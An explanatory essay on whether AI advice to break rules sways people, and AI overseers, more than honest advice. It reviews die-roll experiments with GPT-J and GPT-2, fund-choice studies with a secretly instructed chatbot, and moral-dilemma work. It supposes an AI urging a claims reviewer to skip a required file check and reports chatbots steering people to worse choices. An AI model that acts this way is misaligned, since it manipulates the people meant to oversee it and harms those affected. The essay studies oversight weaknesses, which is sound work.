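# Why harmful AI suggestions may influence human overseers more than beneficial ones

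## Overseers, suggestions and how influence is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person checks what an AI system proposes or does and can correct or stop it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, and many other fields treat it as a last safeguard. This safeguard depends on overseers keeping their own judgement when the system makes a suggestion, but in some experiments people tended to follow advice to break a rule for their own gain, while advice to keep the rule changed little. If people who review AI outputs react in the same way, bad proposals will sway them more than good ones. Most of the evidence comes from people who received advice in laboratory and online games, and there is much less evidence from overseers at work.

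Suppose an AI system at an insurance company processes a claim and proposes to refuse it. Company procedure requires a human reviewer to read the medical file before she confirms a refusal, which takes about an hour. The system recommends skipping the file, on the ground that refusals of this type nearly always stand. If she clicks "approve", she saves an hour, and a man she will never meet loses money the insurer owes him.

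### Who counts as an overseer

The claims reviewer is an overseer because her task is to check, approve, correct or reject what an AI system proposes or does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more strictly, as work that an organisation deliberately assigns to people and trains them to do. Under this definition, overseers monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. Their oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

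In their framework, user and overseer are roles, and one person can hold both. A radiologist who reads scans with a diagnostic tool is its user, and when she notices a false alarm and overrides it, she is also its overseer. The overlap matters because a user often gains something, mostly time, by accepting the output, and the same person then has to judge whether accepting it was right.

### Kinds of suggestion

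A norm-violating suggestion proposes something that a rule or shared moral standard forbids. A self-serving suggestion benefits the person who receives it but disadvantages someone else. The recommendation to skip the medical file is both. A prosocial suggestion, such as a recommendation to read the whole file before deciding, proposes acting honestly or for the benefit of others, often at some personal sacrifice.

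These labels often apply to the same suggestion, but not always. If the system proposes backdating a form so that the insurer escapes a late fee, that breaks a rule, but a reviewer on a fixed salary gains nothing from it. If it proposes that she authorise a payment above her limit under her own name, that also breaks a rule, and she could lose her job. A suggestion to pick the short cases from a shared queue and leave the long ones to a colleague is self-serving, though perhaps no rule forbids it. A suggestion to pay a widow's claim that arrived one day after the deadline even fits two opposed labels, because it violates a norm and is kind.

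The word "harmful" only loosely describes what the experiments tested. Most of them offered people advice that was both norm-violating and self-serving, so their results may not apply to the backdated form or the late claim.

### Four roles for a machine

Behavioural scientists distinguish four roles through which a machine can affect people's behaviour. As a role model, it sets an example, as when a trader copies a manipulative strategy after seeing an algorithm profit from it. As an advisor, it recommends a course of action. As a partner, it takes part in the act, as when a student and a text generator write a fake essay together. As a delegate, it acts on a person's behalf, often towards a goal the person stated without asking how the machine would reach it. For example, a shop owner who lets an algorithm set prices may end up with collusive prices she never asked for.

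AI role models and advisors influence what a person thinks is acceptable, whereas AI partners and delegates make it easier for her to do what she was already inclined to do. A system that waits for approval is an advisor until the reviewer approves the refusal, and becomes her delegate when it carries the refusal out. Experiments on advice cover the advisor stage well but hardly cover the delegate stage.

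### Comparing behaviour with the baseline

To measure influence, experimenters need to know what people would have done without a suggestion. They cannot observe the same person with and without advice at the same moment, so they randomly assign people to groups. One group receives a harmful suggestion, another receives a prosocial one, and a third receives none and serves as the baseline.

Score the behaviour so that a higher number means more rule-breaking. Let B be the baseline average, H the average after a harmful suggestion and G the average after a prosocial ("good") one. The two effects are then

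Effect of harmful suggestions = H − B

Effect of prosocial suggestions = B − G

Each is positive when people move in the direction of the advice. The asymmetry is the claim that harmful suggestions move behaviour further from the baseline than beneficial ones do, which means that

(H − B) − (B − G) = H + G − 2B

is greater than zero, by more than chance would produce.

An experiment without a no-advice group cannot detect an asymmetry, because the gap between H and G is the same whether harmful advice caused all of it or each kind of advice caused half. The baseline also enters the last formula twice, so if the no-advice group happens to come out 0.1 too low, the harmful effect looks 0.1 larger, the prosocial effect looks 0.1 smaller, and the asymmetry looks 0.2 larger. Finding that one effect is statistically significant and the other is not does not establish an asymmetry. Two effects of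 similar size can fall on opposite sides of the threshold by chance, so the difference between them needs its own test.

### The die-roll task and the dictator game

Much of the evidence on dishonest advice comes from the die-roll task, which *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008) introduced with students in Zurich. Each student rolled a die in private and reported the first roll. Reports of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs, and a 6 paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room. They encouraged students to roll again, supposedly to check that the die was fair, so that the die left on the desk would not show the first roll.

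A single report can't prove a lie, since someone who claims a 5 may have rolled one, but the distribution of reports across a group can reveal lying. If everyone were honest, each number would make up about 16.7% of reports. Among 389 first-time participants, 35% reported a 5, which paid the most, and 27% reported a 4, while only 6.4% reported a 6, which paid nothing. If nobody lies to earn less, everyone who reported a 6 was honest. Honest people roll a 6 about one time in six, so an upper estimate of the honest share is six times as large, about 39%. By similar reasoning, at most 22% lied to get the maximum payment. The surplus of 4s came from people who lied but claimed less than the maximum.

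The researchers also ran a version without a die, in which 34 students chose a payment from zero to five francs, and 85% took all five. The sample is small, but the contrast with 35% in the version with a die indicates that the rule about reporting a roll held many people back, which makes the task a reasonable measure of norm-breaking. *Corrupted by Algorithms* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) also cites evidence from outside the laboratory that lying in the task correlates with riding public transport without paying and with missing work for no reason.

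The die-roll task is weaker as a measure of harm to others. *The Truth About Lies*, a 2019 meta-analysis of 565 experiments on dishonesty by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, points out that die-roll tasks have no clearly defined victim, since the experimenter pays and more lying just means a larger total payout. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tried a variant in which the rest of the five francs went to another participant, so that each lie took money from a peer. Reports shifted towards lower numbers, but not significantly, and with 78 people in that condition the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The meta-analysis also found substantial signs of publication bias in almost all measures of dishonesty, which is a reason not to rely on any one striking result.

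Unlike the die-roll task, the dictator game has a victim. One person receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. Keeping everything is selfish and leaves the other player worse off, but it is not a lie and the rules allow it. Advice in a die-roll task therefore tests whether people will break a norm. Advice in a dictator game tests whether they will favour themselves over someone else, and the claims reviewer faces both choices in a single decision.

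### Room to move

Baseline behavior is seldom halfway between the best and the worst that people could do. In Leib and colleagues' version of the die-roll task, participants earned £0.50 for reporting a 1 and another £0.50 for each higher number, up to £3 for a 6. Only dishonest advice changed the average report. Without advice, reports averaged 3.98. Honest advice that worked perfectly would have lowered that average by 0.48, to the 3.5 expected from a fair die. Dishonest advice that worked perfectly would have raised it to 6, an increase of 2.02, or about four times as much.

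This also affects what an experiment can detect. With roughly 200 people per group and reports that vary as widely as these did, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of about 0.15. Advice that halved the dishonest excess would lower the average by 0.24, an effect that an experiment of that size would miss more often than not.

One remedy is to divide each effect by the room available. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, survey field studies of consumers, voters, donors and investors, and they express results wherever possible as a persuasion rate:

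f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups that do what the message urges, eT and eC are the shares that receive the message, and y0 is the share that would have done it anyway. In their example, letters urging people to vote raise turnout by one percentage point. Only 10% of the treatment group receive a letter, and 80% would have voted anyway, so the rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

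In an advice experiment, everyone in the treatment group normally reads the advice, so the exposure term equals one and drops out. Suppose that 20 of every 100 claims reviewers approve an improper refusal without a recommendation. A recommendation to approve raises the number to 36, and a recommendation to read the file lowers it to 16. The raw effects are 16 and 4, a fourfold asymmetry. As shares of the reviewers whose decisions each recommendation could change, the effects are equal, because 16 of 80 and 4 of 20 are both 20%.

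An insurer worried about wrongly refused claims should look at the raw difference, since 16 extra bad approvals leave 16 people out of pocket, however many reviewers resisted the suggestion. Someone who wants to know whether people are more receptive to bad advice than to good also needs the rescaled figure, because the baseline's position alone can produce a raw asymmetry.

The rescaled figure also has problems. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* defines the causal persuasion rate as the probability that a person who would not have acted without the message acts with it, and shows that the usual measure often overstates this rate. Group averages also record only net movement, so if some reviewers follow a recommendation and others react against it, the two effects partly cancel and the average does not show how many did either. The rescaled figure is best used as a check on the raw one.

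### From advice-taker to overseer

A person who reads advice before reporting a die roll is in a similar position to a reviewer who reads a recommendation before deciding a claim. Both can accept or refuse what is proposed, and both may gain by accepting. This similarity is the only argument for applying the experiments to oversight.

Overseers differ from advice-takers in experiments first in their duty. An advice-taker only has to be honest with the experimenter, while an overseer's job is to find fault with proposals, so she probably refuses more bad ones. But because a strict reviewer already approves few bad proposals, a good recommendation can reduce that number only slightly, while a bad one can increase it a lot. The overseer's duty could therefore reduce the total harm and still widen the raw asymmetry. Training should help her recognise a bad proposal, but approving it would still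 save her time.

Overseers are also easier to hold accountable than participants in die-roll experiments. A participant knows that nobody can find out what she rolled, whereas a supervisor can compare an overseer's recorded approval with the file. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi made it impossible to link even the report to the participant, and reports hardly changed. But the roll was secret in both versions of the experiment, so we can't infer from this result how people behave when someone may later check the facts.

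Participants in the advice experiment reported only one roll, while a reviewer may decide dozens of cases in a day. The closest evidence on repetition comes from 111 of the Zurich students who happened to take part twice. The share claiming one of the two highest payments rose from 52% the first time to 77% the second. These students received no advice either time, and two sessions are far fewer than a reviewer would complete in a year, but the increase gives little reason to expect that practice alone keeps people honest.

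An overseer's gain also differs from the £3 paid for a wrong answer, because it can come from how her workplace measures her output. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs over critical engagement. Under such a target, she can improve her numbers by approving files without reading them. She may also approve out of automation bias, following a machine's output because it comes from a machine, regardless of who gains. The two motives look the same in a record of approvals, but they lead to different choices when the system recommends the slow and honest course. Automation bias would lead her to follow that recommendation too, while the wish to save time would not.

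## Dishonest advice and honest advice compared in one experiment

The main evidence for the asymmetry comes from Leib and colleagues, who tested honest and dishonest advice in the same die-roll task. The experiment had 1,817 online participants, and all except a baseline group read advice before reporting a roll. None of them reviewed an AI system's work, so the experiment is evidence about people who receive advice rather than people who oversee AI.

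### How people and a language model wrote the advice

The researchers first hired 367 people through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, to write advice for someone about to roll a die in private. They randomly assigned each writer to argue for honesty or for dishonesty. Writers of honest advice could earn £3 if a reader then reported the true roll, and writers of dishonest advice could earn £3 if a reader reported a 6. To determine the bonuses, the researchers gave four of the texts to readers whose rolls they could see. Writers had to write at least 50 words and could not use numbers or mention their bonus.

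The AI advice came from GPT-J, an open-source language model with six billion parameters. The researchers trained it further on the human texts, separately on the honest and the dishonest ones, and then had it generate new advice of each kind. Two coders who did not know the experimental conditions checked samples of the human and GPT-J texts. The researchers excluded texts that were incoherent, unclear or gave the wrong kind of advice. From the rest, they drew 20 honest and 20 dishonest texts from each source.

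Leib and colleagues published all 80 texts, and the dishonest ones are generally better argued. One GPT-J text includes the line "in this game it pays off to be dishonest!", and several others mention that nobody will know. Both statements were true. At least seven of the 20 honest GPT-J texts warn about getting caught, penalties or lost money, although participants rolled in private and lost nothing by lying. One contains the false claim that "the computer can see everything". Another includes an instruction to check that "both dices are resulting in the same number", which makes no sense in a task with one die. Some dishonest texts also contain mistakes, but their main argument doesn't depend on those mistakes.

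### The nine groups

Participants earned £1.20 for taking part. The researchers also paid a randomly chosen tenth of them £0.50 to £3, depending on the number they reported. Reporting a 1 as a 6 was therefore worth 25p on average, which is little compared with the cost of an hour of a claims reviewer's time.

Participants were randomly assigned to nine groups of about 200 people each. One group received no advice. The other eight covered every combination of honest or dishonest advice, human or AI author, and disclosed or undisclosed source. Participants in the disclosed groups learned whether a person or an algorithm had written their advice, while those in the undisclosed groups learned only that there was a 50% chance of either.

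The average reports were as follows. Three of the disclosed figures (4.59, 4.07 and 3.87) come from adding up the published regression coefficients.

| Advice | Source undisclosed | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest, by AI | 4.59 | 4.61 |
| Dishonest, by a person | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Honest, by AI | 4.00 | 4.07 |
| Honest, by a person | 3.92 | 3.87 |
| None | 3.98 | 3.98 |

All nine groups averaged significantly more than 3.5, the figure expected from honest reports, so some people lied in every group. For their main comparison, Leib and colleagues used AI advice with an undisclosed source. Dishonest advice raised the average from 3.98 to 4.59, an effect of 0.61 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.89. Honest advice should have lowered the average, but it came out at 4.00. (The journal version rounds differently and prints 3.99, 4.60 and 4.01.)

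The share of people who reported a 6, the most profitable number, followed the same pattern. It was 20.7% without advice, 32.4% after dishonest AI advice and 21.9% after honest AI advice. Honest reporting would have produced 16.7%.

The published averages and standard errors are enough to test the difference between the two effects:

H + G − 2B = 4.59 + 4.00 − 2 × 3.98 = 0.63

This figure has a standard error of about 0.26, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.1. In raw points, dishonest AI advice moved people further than honest AI advice, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

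### What the 15% refers to

Publicity about the experiment often gets the size of the effect wrong. Kaye, in *AI found to make people 15% more likely to lie, study warns*, turned it into a change in how many people lie, and a press release from BlueSky Education announced a 15% increase in dishonesty. In fact, 15% is the rise in the average report:

(4.59 − 3.98) / 3.98 = 15%

That average includes the 3.5 points that honest people would report anyway, so the percentage depends on how the die is numbered. If its faces ran from 0 to 5, the same behaviour would give about 20%. The excess over the honest average of 3.5 more than doubled, from 0.48 to 1.09.

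Nobody can read the number of liars from these averages, because a rise of 0.61 could come from many small lies or from fewer large ones. The sixes at least allow a rough estimate of how many people told the most profitable lie. Suppose that a share q of people report a 6 whatever they roll, and that everyone else reports a 6 only after rolling one. The share of sixes is then

1/6 + (5/6) × q

This puts q at about 5% without advice and about 19% after dishonest AI advice. With only 213 people in the group, the 5% can't be distinguished from zero, but the increase in sixes is much larger than chance would explain. "15% more likely to lie" therefore describes the wrong quantity and probably understates the change.

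### Human authors and disclosed machines

Advice from people had much the same effect as advice from GPT-J. Dishonest human advice led to somewhat more reported sixes than dishonest GPT-J advice (38.9% against 32.4%), but the gap could easily be due to chance, and the average reports were almost identical.

Participants could not tell the two sources apart either. Those in the undisclosed groups later guessed who had written their text and could earn £1 for a correct answer. Of the 803 participants, 401 guessed correctly. They guessed "AI" about 57% of the time, whether a person or GPT-J had written the text.

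Disclosing the source made no detectable difference. Among readers of dishonest AI advice, those who knew the source averaged 4.61, and those who didn't averaged 4.59. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.24 to 0.29, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. The first group was certain that an AI had written the advice, but the second group thought there was a 50% chance of it, and most of them may already have had that possibility in mind as they read.

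The two disclosed groups offer a cleaner comparison. People who knew that a person had written their dishonest advice averaged 4.59, and people who knew that an AI had written it averaged 4.61. These groups are closer to the situation of a claims reviewer, who always knows that her recommendation comes from a machine. Knowing the source did not weaken the effect of the dishonest advice, so on this evidence an "AI-generated" label would not protect her.

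The same comparison gives little support for automation bias, at least in this task. People who follow advice because it comes from a machine should follow it more than advice from a stranger, and these participants did not.

### Advisers who earned what their readers earned

Writers of dishonest advice earned their bonus only if a reader reported a 6, which may have made their texts unusually pushy. Leib and colleagues therefore ran four more groups at the same time, with 793 more participants. The 207 new writers earned the same amount as their reader, from £0.50 for a reported 1 to £3 for a reported 6, and could recommend whatever they liked. The researchers trained GPT-J on these texts as well.

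Most of the human writers chose to recommend lying. After screening, 16 of the 20 human texts and 11 of the 20 GPT-J texts promoted dishonesty, and the rest promoted honesty. Participants who read the human texts averaged 4.57 without disclosure and 4.47 with it. For the GPT-J texts, the averages were 4.26 and 4.56. All four averages were above the baseline, although the difference for 4.26 was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.066).

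The mixture of texts allows a rough check on the main result. If dishonest texts raise reports by 0.61 and honest texts have no effect, a set with 80% dishonest texts should raise the average by about 0.49, and a set with 55% by about 0.34. The human texts raised it by 0.59 and 0.48, and the GPT-J texts by 0.27 and 0.58. These figures vary around the predictions about as much as expected for groups of 200. An adviser who recommends cheating only some of the time can apparently still make a group less honest, because the honest recommendations do not cancel out the dishonest ones.

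### What participants thought afterwards

After reporting, participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate, common and justifiable it is to report a higher number than one rolled. The averages below are for the group that received no advice and the two groups that read AI advice without being told its source.

| Reporting a higher number is ... | No advice | Dishonest AI advice | Honest AI advice |
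|---|---|---|---|
| appropriate | 24.7 | 33.7 | 21.9 |
| common | 66.0 | 75.1 | 62.9 |
| justifiable | 29.4 | 41.4 | 28.7 |

Dishonest advice raised all three ratings significantly, while honest advice lowered none of them significantly. Even after dishonest advice, people on average rated lying below the midpoint for both appropriateness and justifiability, so the advice seems to have made the lie more acceptable to them without convincing them it was right.

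These opinions may have led people to lie, or people who had lied may have adjusted their opinions afterwards, so Leib and colleagues draw no causal conclusion. When they held the ratings and the answers about responsibility constant, the gap between dishonest and honest AI advice shrank from 0.59 to 0.40 points, but both explanations predict some shrinkage.

Participants also divided responsibility for their report between themselves and the adviser, on a scale from 0 (fully their own) to 100 (fully the adviser's). In the disclosed groups, they took most of the responsibility themselves, with an average rating of about 28, and whether the adviser was an AI (28.3) or a person (27.0) made little difference. In the undisclosed groups, readers of dishonest AI advice gave an average rating of 26.4, not significantly higher than the 24.0 from readers of honest AI advice.

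Dishonest advice did not ease people's guilt either. On another scale from 0 to 100, average guilt was 8.2 without advice, 11.2 after dishonest advice and 4.1 after honest advice. The lower guilt after honest advice is surprising, since that advice had not changed what people reported. People may have liked being told to do what they were going to do anyway.

### The headroom objection

Honest advice could lower the average report by only 0.48, while dishonest advice could raise it by 2.02. Dividing each effect by its room gives

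Dishonest AI advice: 0.61 / 2.02 = 30%

Honest AI advice: −0.02 / 0.48 = −4%

The gap between the two percentages is uncertain because the second is very imprecise. The confidence interval for honest AI advice runs from a fall of 0.28 in the average report, which would cover 57% of the distance to full honesty, to a rise of 0.31. Relative to how far each could move reports, honest advice may therefore have been nearly twice as effective as dishonest advice, or it may have made reports less honest.

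If honest advice had moved the average through 30% of the available room, as dishonest advice did, the average would have fallen by about 0.15, to roughly 3.84. An experiment with groups of this size would detect such a fall only about one time in six. To detect it four times out of five, the experiment would have needed about 1,700 people in each group.

Combining all four groups that received honest advice gives a somewhat more precise estimate. Their joint average was 3.97, almost exactly the baseline, but the confidence interval still includes a fall of 0.24, which is half the room there was to fall. That room is also only an estimate, because it depends on how much one group of 213 people happened to lie.

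Without advice, 20.7% of participants reported a 6, only 4 points above the 16.7% expected if everyone reported honestly. With honest human advice from an undisclosed source, the share was 19.3%. This 1.4-point drop is well within chance, but because the gap is so small, it can look impressive as a percentage, closing about a third of the gap.

Dishonest advice clearly had a larger effect than honest advice in raw points, but it is unproven that the effect was larger relative to how far scores could move in each direction. The ratings of how common lying is provide a partial check, because they started at 66 and had nearly twice as far to fall as to rise. Dishonest AI advice still raised them by 9.1, while honest AI advice lowered them by only 3.0. Limited room to move cannot explain that difference, although chance could. A better test would use a task in which people without advice average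 about 4.75, midway between the honest average and the maximum.

### The earlier version with GPT-2

An earlier experiment, described in *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), left more room for improvement. The advice came from people and from GPT-2, an older language model, and the 1,572 participants did a different task, which they played in pairs. The first player rolled a die in private and reported a number. The second player saw that report, then rolled and reported a number too. Both earned money only if the two reports matched, from $0.50 each for a pair of 1s to $3 each for a pair of 6s. Only first players received advice.

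A first player who falsely reported a 6 gained nothing unless the second player also reported a 6. The lie could earn money for both players, so advice to lie was partly advice to cooperate. The task is therefore a less pure test of self-serving advice than the later one.

First players averaged 4.22 without advice, 4.99 after dishonest AI advice and 4.22 after honest AI advice when the source of the advice was not disclosed. Dishonest advice raised the average by 0.77 out of a possible 1.78 (43%), while honest advice produced none of a possible 0.72 decrease. The researchers again found no effect of disclosing the source and no difference between human and AI advice.

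If honest advice had also covered 43%, the average would have fallen by about 0.31. With nine groups of roughly 175 people, that is about twice the standard error for this comparison. The average did not fall, which is some evidence against the idea that the two kinds of advice are equally powerful relative to the room each has to move the average. This evidence is suggestive, not conclusive, and it comes from an unusual task.

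### Only the dishonest advice paid

The other main problem is that lying paid more than honesty in both experiments, so the dishonest advice was also the more profitable advice. We can't tell from the results whether people are more receptive to bad advice or to profitable advice, and adding participants wouldn't change that. The same pattern would appear if people wanted an excuse to take the money, or if they followed any advice that earned them more and ignored any that meant earning less.

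Two further groups would help to separate these explanations. One would read advice to tell a lie that loses them money. The other would read advice to be honest in a task where honesty earns money, for instance through a bonus for accurate reports. If people ignored the advice to lie and followed the advice to be honest, the asymmetry would be due largely to pay and little to the advice being wrong.

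How much this matters for an overseer depends on what she gains. The claims reviewer who saves an hour by skipping the medical file is in much the same position as the participants, because the bad proposal is the one that benefits her. If the system proposes backdating a form to spare the insurer a late fee, she gains nothing, and these experiments give no reason to expect her to find the proposal especially persuasive. They also give no reason to expect this of an honest recommendation that saves her time, which neither experiment tested.

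The dishonest advice was also more novel. The instructions already asked participants to report what they had rolled, so the honest texts mostly repeated that request. The dishonest texts proposed something else and often added that nobody could check, which some readers may not have considered. An AI system that reminds a reviewer of a procedure she already knows has the same disadvantage as the honest texts.

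### Replication and newer models

Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, re-ran the analysis of the GPT-J experiment on the original data. They found effects of the same direction, size and significance, and the results held up when they changed the statistical methods. The results are therefore unlikely to come from a coding error or a fragile choice of method. But they collected no new data, so they could not test whether the effects would appear in a new sample. The 2021 experiment is closer to an independent replication, although largely the same team ran it and used a different task.

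Both language models are old (GPT-2 dates from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021), and each participant read only one short, fixed text. A current model can hold a conversation, respond to doubts and adapt its arguments to the person, which might make both dishonest and honest advice more persuasive. GPT-J's honest advice included empty threats and confused instructions. However, honest advice written by humans did no better, so GPT-J's clumsy writing is unlikely to fully explain why honest advice had less influence.

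No published experiment appears to have repeated the comparison with a current model. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, used selfish and prosocial advice from GPT-4, a newer model, but they studied how other people punish those who follow it. Only 60 people made choices after receiving advice or in a comparison group that received none, and the researchers collected those choices just so the punishers could judge them.

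Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) report the closest new evidence in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. They entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before answering, some participants discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some chatted with another participant, and some had no chat. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers. As in a dictator game, keeping the money was selfish, but it broke no rule and required no lie.

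Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Yet participants had rated the chatbot more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers. The estimates are imprecise, since the results are compatible both with the chatbot having no effect and with it lowering donations by about £10 compared with no advice.

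The experiment cannot test the asymmetry, because the researchers did not tell the chatbot which way to argue. The chatbot named a sum in about 64% of conversations, £36.70 on average, while human advisers who named one suggested an average of £35.90. But when the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. Maier and colleagues infer that it had adapted its advice to each person, so its suggestions partly reflected what people already wanted. Researchers could test the asymmetry for selfish and generous advice by keeping this set-up and randomly assigning the chatbot to argue for keeping the money or for giving it away.

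## When beneficial advice works too

In the die-roll experiments, the bad advice is also profitable to follow, so its influence can't be separated from the influence of money. In some other experiments, following bad advice costs the participant money, and in others no money depends on the answer. Participants in these other experiments received advice, arguments or appeals, mostly online, and none were overseers at work.

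### Advice about a choice people want to get right

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked online participants to choose between two index funds. Participants first decided how many units of a fixed income to invest in each of six periods, and then learned the funds' fees. Both funds tracked the same imaginary index, but one charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3%.

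Which fund leaves a participant with more money depends on how much they invest, regardless of how the index performs. Before any growth, someone who invests 45 units per period keeps (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 units with the first fund and (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8 with the second. Someone who invests 100 units keeps 89.2 with the first and 91.2 with the second. The better choice changes at about 67 units, which is hard to see without doing the calculation.

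Some participants chose a fund alone. Others first had a live chat with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model that the researchers had secretly instructed to promote one of the two funds, picked at random. Of the 300 people who chose alone, 63.7% chose the better fund. The share was 87.2% when the chatbot promoted the better fund and 34.4% when it promoted the worse one.

Bad advice had the larger raw effect, 29.3 percentage points against 23.6 for good advice. But with about 300 people in each group, the difference between these effects has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The headroom check reverses the order. Good advice could raise the share by at most 36.3 points, while bad advice could lower it by 63.7:

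Good advice: 23.6 / 36.3 = 65%

Bad advice: 29.3 / 63.7 = 46%

The 95% confidence interval for this 19-point gap is roughly 2 to 35 points. Relative to how much room there was for change, good advice probably worked better.

The bad advice here was harmful in a different sense from advice to lie, because it broke no rule and harmed only the person who followed it. Nobody had a reason to want the worse fund, so people who chose it did so by mistake rather than from temptation. At the index's average growth, the wrong fund would have cost the two investors in the example only about 4p and 6p, so some participants may have decided that checking was not worth the trouble.

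Human advisers also moved choices in both directions, though less than the chatbot did. When other participants acted as advisers and earned a commission for promoting a fund, 80.1% of investors chose the better fund if their adviser promoted it, and 48.8% did if the adviser promoted the worse one. In another version, investors learned that their bank provided the chatbot and that a participant playing the bank could earn a bonus from their choice, but not which fund triggered the bonus. The shares choosing the better fund were 90.0% when the chatbot promoted it and 35.2% when it promoted the worse one, almost the same as with the neutral chatbot, so this general warning did not protect investors.

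A claims reviewer is in a similar position when the system recommends one of two readings of an obscure policy clause and neither saves her time. If she reacts like these investors, she will tend to accept the recommendation whether it is right or wrong. The damage then depends mainly on how often the system is wrong.

### Moral dilemmas with nothing to gain

Experiments on moral dilemmas test advice without money at stake. In a 2023 experiment, Krügel and others showed people ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. According to Leib and colleagues' summary, most people who read advice to make the sacrifice agreed with it, and only a minority of those who read advice against it disagreed.

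In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used whole conversations instead of a single piece of advice. They set up one version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to argue from rules, such as the rule against deliberately harming someone, and another to argue from outcomes, such as the number of lives saved. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the versions and gave their own judgement after each.

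The researchers scored the answers with a method called process dissociation, which separates respect for rules from concern for outcomes. In ten of the dilemmas the two principles conflict, because a harmful act would produce the better outcome. In the other ten they agree, because the act does too little good to justify the harm. Let C be the share of conflicting dilemmas in which a person rejects the harmful act, and A the share of agreeing dilemmas in which she rejects it. Her scores are

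Outcome score: U = A − C

Rule score: D = C / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects the harm in nine of the ten agreeing dilemmas and five of the ten conflicting ones has an outcome score of 0.4 and a rule score of 0.83.

One of the two experiments, with 274 people in the United States, included a control group that answered alone. Compared with that group, the rule-based model raised the rule score by 0.77 standard deviations and lowered the outcome score by 0.75. The outcome-based model raised the outcome score by 0.67 and left the rule score almost unchanged. Arguments for keeping a rule were therefore at least as effective as arguments for breaking one to do more good. Neither position is simply the bad one, and participants gave up nothing by adopting either.

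The effects also lasted. In the other experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone, discussed them with a model a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rule score and 0.98 on the outcome score. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments. But everyone saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

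Rule-based arguments may also affect people's views on subjects that nobody discussed. In the experiment with a control group, participants also rated 11 imagined new policies, including compulsory organ donation and enforced quarantine. Participants whose rule scores the model had raised tended to be less willing to vote for these policies. This link comes from a statistical model relating the scores to the ratings, so it is weaker evidence than the change in the scores.

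### Why one-sided pressure cannot show an asymmetry

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, also used moral dilemmas, but they pushed people in only one direction. Their 165 participants in Russia included a control group that answered without influence. The rest answered aloud after hearing scripted answers, either from actors posing as other participants or from a supposed AI system, which was a set of recordings in a robotic voice. One group heard only the AI's answer, and another also heard a sentence or two of reasons.

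In 12 of the experiment's 18 dilemmas, the scripted answer went against accepted moral norms, and the researchers counted agreement with it as conformity. In the other six, the scripted answer followed those norms, and agreement did not count as conformity. The experiment could therefore show how far people moved towards answers that violated a norm, but not how far an AI could move them towards answers that followed one.

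The six remaining dilemmas cannot fill that gap, because most people would have given the accepted answer anyway, leaving little for the AI to change. A proper comparison would need an AI system that argues for the norm in dilemmas where many people depart from it when left alone. Even the direction of the pressure is uncertain here, because Venerina and colleagues describe the scripted answers as rule-based in their methods but later conclude that the AI's reasons drew people away from rule-based judgements.

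In the experiment, the AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human group did, and clearly more than the AI that gave only answers. Participants also wrote their answers down privately. Among participants who heard the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% among those who heard an AI give reasons. People often went along with the human group only in public, while those who agreed with the AI's reasons mostly agreed in private too. So an approval screen that gives a plausible reason for skipping a medical file may be more persuasive than one that only marks a button as recommended.

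### Games in which cooperation can pay

Babin and Chauhan (2026) found in *Chatbot or Humanaut?* that advice from people and advice from generative AI both increased prosocial behaviour in three games. The instructions in the paper's 2024 appendix show that the cost of being prosocial differs greatly between the games.

In the stag hunt, two players choose between a safe option and a cooperative one. The safe option pays 50 tokens, worth a cent each, whatever the other player does. The cooperative option pays each player 100 tokens if both choose it, and nothing to a player who chooses it alone. So anyone who thinks the other player is more likely than not to cooperate can also expect to earn more by cooperating.

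In the public goods game, two players each have 100 tokens and can put any number into a common fund. The fund grows by half, and the players split it equally. Each token a player puts in returns 0.75 tokens to her and 0.75 to the other player, so she loses a quarter of a token while the two together gain half a token. In the dictator game, a player gets nothing back from a token she gives away.

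Babin and Chauhan report that human advice made people 14% more likely to choose the cooperative option in the stag hunt. It also raised contributions by 19% in the public goods game and gifts by 8% in the dictator game. In their summary, they say only that AI advice also increased prosocial behaviour, but less than human advice did.

The rise was smaller in the dictator game, where giving costs the most, than in the public goods game. That fits a self-interest explanation, although the games differ in other ways too. The experiment wasn't designed to compare good and bad advice. People who had just played wrote the human advice, and the researchers asked them how best to play rather than to argue for generosity or selfishness. In at least one version, players chose whether to read human or AI advice, so those who chose human advice may have been more cooperative to begin with.

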